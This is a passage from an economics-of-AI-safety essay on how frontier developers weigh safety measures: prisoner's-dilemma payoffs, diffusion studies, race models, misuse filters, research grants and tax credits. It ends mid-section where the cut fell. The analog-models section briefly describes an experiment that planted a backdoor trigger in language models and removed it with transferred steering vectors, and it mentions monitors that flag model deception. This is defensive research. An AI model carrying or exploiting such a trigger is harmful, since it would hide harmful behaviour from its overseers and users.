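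There is a 19 per cent chance that at least four of the five developers adopt, and the same chance that at most one does. In the example where each developer starts with a 2 per cent risk, the total risk could be anywhere from 1.0 to 9.6 per cent without any change in policy.

Neither households nor AI developers decide entirely independently. A rise in electricity prices affects all households at once, so solar adoption is less predictable than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. Developers watch one another, and if all five copied the first to decide, either all of them would adopt a safety measure or none would.

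### What five companies can prove

With so few developers, it is also hard to tell whether a policy worked. Researchers can measure a solar rebate's effect by comparing many purchases made with and without it, because chance differences between households largely cancel out. Five companies are too few for chance differences to cancel out in this way.

If a policy raised each of the five developers' chance of adopting from 50 to 70 per cent, which would be a large effect, the chance that exactly four would adopt would rise from 16 to 36 per cent. A policymaker who gave even odds that the policy works this well or does nothing, and then saw exactly four developers adopt, should be about 70 per cent confident that it had worked. That is useful evidence, but few people would call it proof. If the policy is a law that applies to all five at once, there is also no untreated group for comparison.

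Counting models instead of companies gives more decisions, but not many more independent ones. A developer that had an outside evaluator test its last model will probably do the same with the next, and the same few people will make the decision.

Evidence about frontier developers therefore has to come largely from models and case histories. A model can show what follows from an assumption, such as that risks add up across developers or that they depend on the leader, but it is less reliable for estimating how large an effect is. Gan's main scenario assumes that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research. If the period of rapid progress lasts less than about 13 months, companies in the model would not choose to spend that much, however much winning depends on speed.

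Case histories have an advantage when there are only a few companies, because an investigator can examine all of them. The best ones establish what a company planned before a policy appeared, who argued for changing the plan, and what reason they gave at the time. A dated memo showing that a company scheduled an outside test only after a law required one is better evidence than a count of how many companies now run such tests. But companies seldom release such memos, and their public accounts may overstate the role of good intentions.

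## Why a large developer adopts a safety measure or declines it

A household considering solar panels mostly compares one quote with its electricity bills. A frontier developer considering a safety measure has more to weigh, and its decision depends partly on its rivals.

A large developer can benefit from a misuse filter, which blocks dangerous requests and often dangerous answers. The filter makes attackers less likely to use the developer's model, and an attack that did use it would be a disaster for the company as well as the victims. The filter may also win the trust of banks, hospitals and other customers that want a supplier without scandals. If something does go wrong, a court will probably be more lenient with a company that took precautions.

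However, the filter uses computing power because it has to run alongside the model. It also makes the product less useful whenever it blocks something harmless, such as a biology student's question about a virus. Both drawbacks last for as long as the developer keeps the filter. Building and testing it may also delay a release. The delay happens only once, but it may come just as a rival is about to launch.

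A misuse filter is worth less to a developer whose rivals have none, because people it blocks can often misuse a rival's model instead, and customers who dislike refusals can switch to a rival.

As with pollution, much of the harm a filter prevents would otherwise fall on outsiders, including the developer's rivals. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one company destroys every company's business, but each company counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

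### Two developers and one safety measure

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to adopt a safety measure (all figures here are invented). Adopting it costs a developer $60 million a year in computing, staff and lost usefulness. It also makes a serious incident less likely, which is worth $40 million a year to that developer and another $40 million to its rival, because a scandal at either company would frighten the customers and regulators of both. If only one developer adopts the measure, some of its customers switch to its rival, taking $30 million of profit with them.

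The table shows each developer's yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither adopting.

| | B adopts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A +20, B +20 | A −50, B +70 |
| **A declines** | A +70, B −50 | A 0, B 0 |

If both developers adopt, each gets two benefits of $40 million and pays $60 million, which leaves $20 million. Both prefer this to neither adopting. But if B adopts, A makes $70 million by declining and only $20 million by adopting. If B declines, A loses $50 million by adopting and nothing by declining. Declining is better for A by $50 million whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both decline. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

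The table describes a single decision, but real developers face each other again with every model. If A drops the measure and B responds by dropping it a year later, A gains an extra $50 million in the first year but loses $20 million each year after that, so the gain is gone after another two and a half years. A patient developer might therefore keep the measure, provided that its rival would soon notice if it didn't.

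Some researchers dispute the payoffs themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a similar table for two rivals deciding whether to race towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can. The paper argues against the view that racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. It says that racing makes disasters more likely, that the prize may be smaller than racers expect, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If the last point is right, a company will seldom get to race alone.

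### Which changes make both developers adopt

Adoption becomes the better choice in the table only if the $50 million gap is closed. A subsidy of $30 million a year for each developer would leave both declining. A subsidy of $55 million each would persuade both and cost the public $110 million a year. A fine or an expected legal bill of $55 million for declining would also persuade them, without using public money.

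Lowering the measure's cost would also work, but only if the cost fell below $10 million. A developer that adopts the measure alone saves $40 million by avoiding incidents but loses $30 million from customers who leave. Halving the cost from $60 million to $30 million would not change its decision.

Customers can change the result more easily. If they preferred the safer product, a developer that adopted alone would gain the $30 million of profit instead of losing it. Adoption would then earn the developer $10 million (40 − 60 + 30), without a subsidy or a fall in the cost. If customers simply stopped switching, adoption would still lose the developer $20 million.

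Now suppose that customers notice a developer without the measure only when its rival has it, and that this costs the lone decliner $60 million. Its payoff falls from 70 to 10, which is less than the 20 it would get by adopting. Both adopting is now stable, because neither gains by dropping out, but so is neither adopting, because a developer that moves first still loses 50. If A thinks that B will adopt with probability p, then adopting is better for A when

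20p − 50(1 − p) > 10p

which means that p has to be above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. A would probably like to settle the matter by talking to B, but competition law may limit what the two can agree. A legal requirement on B alone would be enough to persuade A.

### Power plants, steel furnaces and bank machines

Economists have long studied how large firms take up new technology, but those technologies were meant to save money or attract customers, not to protect the public. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, followed twelve important innovations through four industries: coal mining, steel, railways and brewing. In his model, firms imitate one another, so the share of the remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period rises with the share that have already adopted it. The rate of adoption also depends on how profitable the innovation is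 and how large an investment it requires.

According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took five to ten years on average before half the firms in an industry began using an innovation. Profitability and capital cost explained about nine-tenths of the variation in how quickly innovations spread. Mansfield later wrote in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to start using an innovation.

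Suppose that five AI developers imitate one another, and that each one yet to adopt a measure has a yearly chance of doing so equal to half the share that already have (an invented rate). With one adopter, each of the other four has a 10 per cent chance, and there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them follows that year. With four adopters, the last developer has a 40 per cent chance. Imitation is therefore slowest at the beginning, when an outside push would help most.

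Rose and Joskow (1988), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, studied 144 American electric utilities that built power plants between 1950 and 1980. They looked at two designs that use high-pressure steam to save fuel. By 1980, 93 utilities had adopted a design that ran at 2,400 pounds per square inch, but only 39 had adopted the more radical "supercritical" design, which ran at higher pressure.

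Large utilities adopted earlier partly because they built more often. Rose and Joskow give the example of two utilities whose demand grows by 10 per cent a year. One with 1,000 megawatts of capacity needs a new 100-megawatt unit next year, while one with 100 megawatts may not need one for ten years. The larger utility will adopt first even if both are equally keen on the new design. When Rose and Joskow compared only decisions made when utilities were building, the effect of size on adoption of the 2,400-pound design fell by half. Utilities with expensive fuel were also considerably more likely to choose it, as were utilities owned by investors instead of local governments or cooperatives.

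Comparisons of how quickly AI developers adopt a safety measure also need to account for how often they release models. A developer that releases six models a year has six times as many chances to add the measure as one that releases a single model, so the first to adopt it is not necessarily the most committed to safety.

The supercritical plants also show that adoption has to include keeping a technology in use. They proved unreliable and expensive to maintain in the 1970s. Hardly any utilities chose them for the first time after 1975, and some that had built them went back to older designs.

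*The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms* (Oster, 1982) examines how steel plants replaced the open hearth furnace with the basic oxygen furnace. It compares individual plants because plants within the same company could differ widely. How quickly a plant switched depended on the size of its company and on the features of the plant that made the new furnace profitable. But Rose and Joskow report that larger steel companies were slower to switch. The larger companies do not seem to have lacked the opportunity, since Oster found that replacing an old furnace before it wore out could be profitable, which was not true of power plants.

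### Does concentration speed adoption?

The findings on size do not settle whether an industry with few firms adopts faster than one with many. Rose and Joskow could not test this because nearly every utility had a local monopoly, and Oster studied firms within a single industry. Banks offer a better test because a few banks dominate some local markets but not others. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, found that a bank without automatic teller machines was more likely to install them in the next period if it was larger or operated in a more concentrated local market.

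However, Rose and Joskow describe a 1987 study by Levin, Levin and Meisel, which found that grocery shops in concentrated markets were slower to adopt optical scanners, although shops with a larger market share were quicker. Even for bank machines, concentration may have speeded adoption only temporarily. *Behind the Diffusion Curve* reports that it did so only while a small proportion of the banks in a market had the machines. Hannan et al. (1987) found that a bank was also more likely to adopt them once its competitors had.

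One explanation for these mixed results is that concentration has opposite effects on adoption. A firm with few rivals keeps more of the benefit of a new technology, but it also risks less by not adopting it. Which effect is stronger could easily differ between cash machines and grocery scanners.

*Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) showed that even identical firms with perfect information will adopt a cost-saving technology one after another if each new adopter gains less from it than the one before. The first firm gains the most, so someone has a reason to go first. The first developer to adopt a misuse filter may instead benefit the least, because attackers can still use every other model, though it might gain a reputation for safety that later adopters could not match.

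Concentration should also help in another way, because a developer with a large share of the industry suffers more of the damage from an industry-wide scandal. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one willing to take more risk for speed, if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. This suggests that five developers would behave better than fifty, but the evidence from banks and shops is too mixed to confirm it.

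### What the race models add

The payoff table treats a safety measure as a yearly cost. A measure that slows a developer down may also make it fall behind in a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each team's score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster gives every team a payoff of zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in its summary of the model. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to one another.

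If the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses the highest safety level that will keep its rival from overtaking it. Suppose it is ahead by 0.2 and losing is worth nothing, so e is 1. The rival would abandon all safety to win, so the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Losing would give the rival the same payoff, since half of 0.4 is 0.2. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

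In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes the race closer and therefore more dangerous. If each team's skill is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and losing is worth nothing, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

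Later models have companies compete over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe developer pays an extra cost and moves more slowly, while an unsafe one risks a setback that wipes out its own gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public discovers an unsafe developer's behaviour and refuses to buy its products. As a rough example, suppose two developers share a market worth $100 million a round in proportion to their speed, an unsafe developer is one and a half times as fast as a safe one, and safety costs $10 million. If both are safe, each makes $40 million. If one cuts corners, it gets 60 per cent of the market, or $60 million, but nothing if customers find out. Cutting corners is therefore less profitable on average than staying safe only if the chance of discovery is above one-third, and the model's prize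 for finishing first would raise that threshold.

The most recent models differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it cannot, no matter how large the catastrophe. Both sides suffer the catastrophe regardless of who causes it, so it cancels out when each compares deploying first with coming second, leaving only the fear of being beaten.

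Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because, in their model, the companies' choices affect the danger and each company can respond to the other. When the danger is low, the companies race, and no equilibrium keeps them both at a safe pace permanently. When it is intermediate, racing and keeping a safe pace are both possible. Gan, summarising their results, adds that high danger rules out perpetual racing. The outcome also depends on the history of the race. Two companies that are level will pause if they are slightly beyond the point of safety but keep racing if they are far beyond it.

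In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But if they cannot properly observe whether the others have stopped, each keeps going in the hope that another will stop first. *Racing to Ruin* points out that Armstrong and colleagues could not capture this problem because everyone in their model chooses only once. Their result that information is dangerous may therefore be misleading as advice. Although knowing how close a rival is can encourage a company to cut corners, knowing that the rival has stopped can allow it to stop too.

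Gan tries to measure how much of the companies' hurry comes from competition. In the main scenario, the three companies' race takes 18 months, and a common limit on research would stretch it to 69. At the racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. A company that was merely impatient would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025 if it counted all the hazard that its own speed adds. It counts only a third, so it would want a reduction of 0.0075, which is still less than a tenth of 0.083. Gan concludes that the prize for arriving early must explain the rest of the hurry.

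The size of this effect is partly an assumption, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. It also depends on which cause one removes first. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition explains 65 per cent of the extra risk when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent when that chance is 25 per cent.

In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing on safety research instead of a twentieth would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Companies would still have an incentive to hurry, because the prize for arriving first would remain.

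### A model provider and its business customers

Race models leave out the customers, who might pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (October 2026) considers one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves money, but it sometimes gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to penalties.

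The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide whether to add their own safety training and finally compete for customers. Training means collecting examples of good and bad behaviour, and more examples lead to fewer accidents. An agency's own examples suit its business better, but the provider's training benefits every agency.

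Competition encourages the agencies to invest in safety. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Because part of its gain is the other agencies' loss, the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays for all of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit through its fees, a share that depends on its bargaining power. Suppose it has half of the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and the usefulness of its examples to the agencies grows with the square root of how many it supplies. If the agencies also do their own training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will supply a quarter of the number of examples that would be best for the industry. Together, the agencies would gladly pay for more, but each negotiates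 separately and none wants to pay for an improvement that helps its rivals.

The agencies then fill the gap themselves. The provider's choice affects the model's final level of safety only when the agencies have stopped investing. Until then, it wastes money, because each agency pays for work that the provider could have done once.

Tsoy states that the model covers only smaller errors and leaves out catastrophic risk. This is a serious limit for frontier AI, because the mechanism depends on businesses being harmed by their own chatbot's mistakes. A travel agency does not lose a booking when somebody else uses the same AI to learn about a pathogen, and the victims of a catastrophe take no part in the negotiation over fees. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, and the main model has only one provider, so customers cannot switch to a less restrictive competitor.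 Both assumptions make the provider's position easier than a real frontier developer's.

### Why developers adopted misuse filters

Misuse filters are a useful check on these accounts because developers did adopt them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with monitors for dangerous biological requests. Each company described its decision as a precaution, since neither had firm evidence that its model would significantly help a novice.

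Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a pair of filters, one for requests and one for answers, added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a design in which a lightweight check reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more computing. Anthropic reported that this design added about 1 per cent to the computing needed and refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

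If the whole $60 million cost in the payoff table were for computing at the 2025 rate, the 2026 design would cut it to about $2.5 million. A developer that adopted alone would then gain $7.5 million (40 − 2.5 − 30), and both developers would adopt without any policy. This is the strongest evidence so far for Steinhardt's hope that cheaper oversight will become normal practice.

But Anthropic and OpenAI adopted filters without waiting for the cheaper design. The filters running in 2025 may have cost less than the published version because they covered only a few subjects, but a developer with the payoffs in the table would have declined even at half the published version's cost. So the table must be wrong about these two companies in some way. They may have feared an incident much more than the table implies, or expected few customers to leave over refusals that most people would never see.

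Prior commitments also influenced the decision. Anthropic's safety framework already required stronger protection for models above a certain level of danger, and the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached it. OpenAI had a similar framework. Dropping a published promise just as it began to apply would have been embarrassing, a disadvantage of declining that is not in the table.

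Tsoy's mechanism explains little here, because few business customers would pay more for a filter against weapons requests. Mansfield's account of imitation explains the timing better. The two companies acted about two months apart, compared with years in coal or steel, although both had been working on filters for some time and OpenAI may not have been copying anyone.

Race models predict that a company will resist anything that delays its next model. Developers' use of safety filters is consistent with that prediction, because filters take little of the time or computing power needed to develop the next model. They run mostly on the computers that serve customers, and engineers can build them while the model is still in training. Three weeks of outside testing before release would delay the model, so a developer's willingness to run filters is weak evidence that it would accept the testing.

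## Paying for safety research: grants and tax credits

Research made Anthropic's misuse filters cheap, and the company published the design, so a rival can build similar filters without paying for the research. These knowledge spillovers give each developer a reason to leave such research to others.

Suppose that $100 million of research would save each of five developers $35 million on a safety measure (the figures are invented). Together they would save $175 million, so the research is worth doing, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $65 million. The problem would remain with only two developers, if each stood to save $60 million. A research grant, unlike a solar rebate, therefore doesn't depend on having many marginal adopters. These figures also leave out the benefit to people other than the developers, which strengthens the case for public money.

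Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, they could share the cost of safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests requiring them to insure against catastrophes, perhaps through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They would then in effect be running a joint venture on safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up but still calls public grants essential. He doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative techniques unrelated to their customers' existing products.

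Some safety research needs no public money. Trout points out that a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over rivals, so developers surely spend heavily on that problem. Work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no such reward. In a survey he cites, 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher or much higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question gave biased AI as an example, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with developers' incentives.

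### From a university to a frontier model

A grant can pay for safety research, such as a university team's work on a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and flags signs of deception. But the research doesn't make anyone safer until a developer uses the results.

The team first needs a realistic model. Open-weight models allow this kind of research, but frontier developers usually keep their best models' parameters private. Even researchers who only send requests to a closed model may risk losing access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws.

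Next, someone has to test the monitor on a frontier model with real traffic to see how much it catches and how often it raises false alarms. Only the developer has the model, logs and computers to do this. Then the developer's engineers have to build the monitor into the system that trains the model or serves customers, which takes them away from other work. Finally, someone has to maintain the monitor, because one tuned to one model may fail on the next.

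If each of these four steps had an even chance of success, one idea in sixteen would reach lasting use. Public money could make the first step almost certain, which would raise the share to about one in eight. Raising it further requires the consent of a company that controls the second and third steps. A university with a better solar cell can approach many competing manufacturers, and if they all refuse, a new company can enter the business. The team with the monitor can ask perhaps five companies, each of which may have a release date to meet.

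Safety ideas do sometimes reach deployed systems. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Trout notes that the method remains central to frontier systems. But unlike the university's monitor, it came from researchers who already worked inside AI companies, and it made the models much more useful to customers.

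### Small copies for outside researchers

One proposal would make the first step easier for everybody. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small open version within one to three months. The developer would train this analog model, which would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters, on the same data and then distil the frontier model into it, so that the small model learns to imitate the large one.

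Upadhyay and colleagues at the company Martian estimate that an analog model with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. At that price, if five developers each released six models a year, the scheme would cost them a total of $2.8 million a year. Participation would be voluntary or subsidised in the first year and compulsory afterwards.

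The proposal depends on whether a method that works on the small model also works on the large one. In an experiment led by a co-author of the proposal, researchers planted a back door, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, in several models. In a model with half a billion parameters, they found a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. When they translated it into models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to below 5 per cent. Another group moved vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

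The largest size gap in these experiments was therefore a factor of eight, whereas an analog model would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the methods to keep working across that wider gap because models of different sizes seem to represent concepts in similar ways. They may be right about familiar behaviours such as refusing requests, but a danger that appears only in the largest models, such as skilful deception over a long task, may have no counterpart in the analog model.

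If attacks carry over from the analog model to the full-scale one as well as safety methods do, criminals could practise on the analog. Upadhyay and colleagues propose that the developer check for this before publishing the analog, which is one reason for the delay of up to three months. But a developer that releases a model every two months could be selling the next one before outsiders got the analog. Even a perfect analog would provide only access, and full-scale testing would still be left to the developer.

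### What public programmes have paid for

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs *The Alignment Project*, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Grantees can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from the institute's researchers.

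The fund is large for this field. Britain first announced £15 million for it. In the previous year, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, according to a calculation in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The money now comes from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

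The UK AI Security Institute's grant conditions resemble those of ordinary research contracts. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers, but a small team has to cover the first month's salaries itself unless the institute makes an exception.

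None of the conditions ensures that companies will adopt the results. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also belong to the coalition, so some companies that could adopt the results have an interest in them. But Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI wanted outside teams to explore ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. Such ideas are worth funding but are probably the hardest to get into a company's product. OpenAI also said frontier developers are uniquely positioned to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models.

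The Alignment Project's account of its work describes grants it has awarded but no techniques that a developer has put into use. It announced its first grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to call this a failure. The government promised a second round when it announced those grants, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

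Other programmes are smaller or address different problems. The institute has also awarded about £4 million to 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as healthcare and energy grids (Cummings, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, 2026). Hospitals and energy network companies would be the main adopters of the resulting techniques, so these have more potential users. Among private developers, Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The work must concern open-weight models, so researchers don't need to ask for access.

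A funder that wants the techniques it supports to be used in frontier models could reserve part of each grant for a full-scale test and release the money once a developer agrees to run one. If developers refused, the funder would at least know where the idea had stalled and could ask why.

### A tax credit for the developer's own research

Since the developer controls the later steps, a government could pay it to do the research itself. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), estimate that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems more powerful than on making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, alongside incentives for customers who buy safer products. Developers whose systems later proved unsafe would have to repay their tax benefits, which would fund public safety work. The tax scholar Narotzki, reviewing an earlier version,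 says the credit would cover spending such as alignment research, tests against malicious attacks, interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its answers) and staff training.

A separate proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), sets the credit at 25 per cent. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group lobbied Republicans to include it in that year's budget package. The resulting law instead let companies immediately deduct the cost of domestic research, whatever its purpose.

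A 25 per cent tax credit is worth more if it reduces a developer's tax bill, as a true credit does, than if it only reduces taxable income. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the proposal with an imaginary developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The developer's credit is $10 million, but Haykel treats that sum as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, the exemption would save the developer only $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of its research spending. He also suggests that developers operating at a loss could receive the credit as a refund, since they might have no tax to reduce.

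Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on qualifying research and receives a true credit of 25 per cent, or $250 million. That is more than seven times the Alignment Project's whole first round. But it would equal about 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an August 2026 Reuters report citing one source.

Most of the $250 million could also pay for research that the developer would have done anyway. If the credit led it to spend $1.1 billion instead of $1 billion and applied to the full amount, taxpayers would pay $275 million for an extra $100 million of research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's requirement that developers spend more than the previous year doesn't solve this, because in Haykel's example the credit still applies to the full amount once the developer qualifies.

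If the credit covered only the increase, the same extra research would cost taxpayers $25 million. But a baseline that moves up each year weakens the incentive. An extra $100 million this year would earn the developer $25 million now but raise next year's baseline by $100 million, cutting next year's credit by $25 million if its spending were still growing. A baseline fixed at some past year's spending avoids this, although a fast-growing developer would soon spend far more than the baseline.

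### "These firms are rich"

Large AI developers can afford safety research without help, but Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that a subsidy could still influence where they spend their money. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 subsidised research on diseases too rare to interest pharmaceutical companies, which also had plenty of money. According to Arbel, the subsidy changed where those companies spent their next dollar, and regulators approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the following decades. An AI safety credit would work the same way, by influencing where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

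Besides the drug credit, the act gave a company seven years of exclusive rights to sell its drug for a disease once regulators had found the drug safe and effective. A safety technique leads to no separate product and faces no equivalent test. LegisTrack's *Cameron's Law* describes a bill from October 2025 that would restore the drug credit from 25 to 50 per cent of the cost of clinical tests. The AI proposal starts at the lower rate of 25 per cent and includes no exclusive sales rights.

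Arbel's reply still works for close decisions. Suppose a team of engineers costs $20 million a year and is worth $26 million to the company on a product or $22 million on safety (these figures are also invented). Without a credit, the company would choose the product. A 25% credit, or $5 million, would raise the net value of the safety work from $2 million to $7 million, above the product's $6 million, and the company would move the team to safety. But suppose a chip cluster costs $200 million a year and is worth $400 million on products or $220 million on safety. The same 25% credit would raise the net value of the safety work from $20 million to $70 million, still well below the $200 million from products.

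A tax credit for safety research would also compete with tax breaks for other research. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, the existing federal credit is worth up to 20 per cent of qualifying spending above a base, or 14 per cent under a simpler method. If a developer could not claim both credits for the same work, the safety credit's advantage would be only 5 to 11 percentage points. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports changing the rules so that the existing credit covers more rented computing, which would make capability research cheaper as well.

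### OpenAI's 20 per cent

Arbel's example of misallocated money is a promise OpenAI made in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by that date. Arbel writes that the team got 1 to 2 per cent, a figure that daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* traces to an investigation by the New Yorker.

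Kahn's earlier account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), relies on about half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, less than a year after announcing it.

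A breach of the promise would also have been hard to prove. The promise covered four years, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count the 20 per cent. That figure might have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, a team receiving 1 to 2 per cent was on schedule when OpenAI disbanded it.

A tax credit probably would not have rescued the team. OpenAI was already paying the researchers, but the team lacked chips, and a 25 per cent credit is least likely to change how a company allocates chips that have more profitable uses. Kahn's sources also say that the team lost its only strong advocate after its co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, backed the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. A credit might have helped a little there by giving the remaining staff a financial argument when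 the company divided up its computing each quarter. To claim the credit, OpenAI would also have had to decide how to count the computing, because companies must document their claims.

### Is it safety research or a better product?

A credit for safety research also needs a definition of safety research, which is hard to write because much of the work also has commercial value. Reducing invented facts, for example, makes a medical chatbot both safer and easier to sell. Arbel acknowledges that studies have found many safety benchmarks to be strongly correlated with general capability, so a developer could score better on them by building a more capable model. He calls this the most serious objection and proposes that developers attest to their claims and submit to audits.

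He adds that developers already have every incentive to spend on capability, so it would be irrational to set up elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a company could claim the subsidy without diverting it, by relabelling work it already does. For a developer with $1 billion of borderline projects, this could be worth $250 million a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's list would make relabelling easy, since its eight areas include data privacy and research on how people and AI work together. Narotzki reports that the proposal he reviewed would start with broad but verifiable categories and refine them later, and he warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge the claims.

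A narrower list would exclude some useful work but be much harder to abuse. It could start with tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling an AI system that its developer doesn't trust, which Trout names among the promising lines of research. Few customers would pay for either. The small number of developers also helps, because a tax authority that receives five large claims a year can have outside specialists read every one, which would be impossible with thousands.

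Governments could also pay companies for results rather than for what they spend on research. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether the United States or Britain will enact tax incentives before 2029 for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. Under such a law, a company would gain nothing by relabelling other work as safety research, but people would first have to agree on what the audit should test.

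### Licensing safety patents

Patents could reward a safety invention without public spending. Normally, a patent holder can refuse to let rivals use its invention, which would be dangerous if it left four of five developers without a good safety measure. So Arbel would require developers to license safety patents to everyone on fair terms, for modest royalties. As a hypothetical example, if a technique cost $60 million to develop and four rivals each paid $5 million a year to use it, the inventor would recover that cost in three years.

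However, a royalty makes the measure more expensive for companies that may already be reluctant to adopt it. It would also be hard to collect, because a rival can use a training method without outsiders knowing. And a developer may prefer to give the technique away, since a scandal at a rival can also frighten the developer's own customers. A licensing rule would matter most for a technique so attractive to customers that its inventor wanted to keep it to itself, and market forces would already favour such techniques.

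Arbel's own example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its competitors use. Although the design was free, adoption was slow. American law began to require seat belts in new cars in 1968, and wearing three-point belts took decades to become a universal habit.

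## Paying for purchases: rebates, guaranteed orders and procurement

When companies are slow to adopt a good safety measure, as they were with Volvo's seat belt, a government can pay them or their customers to use it. Clean energy policy relied heavily on such payments, and economists have studied their effects closely.

### California's shrinking rebate

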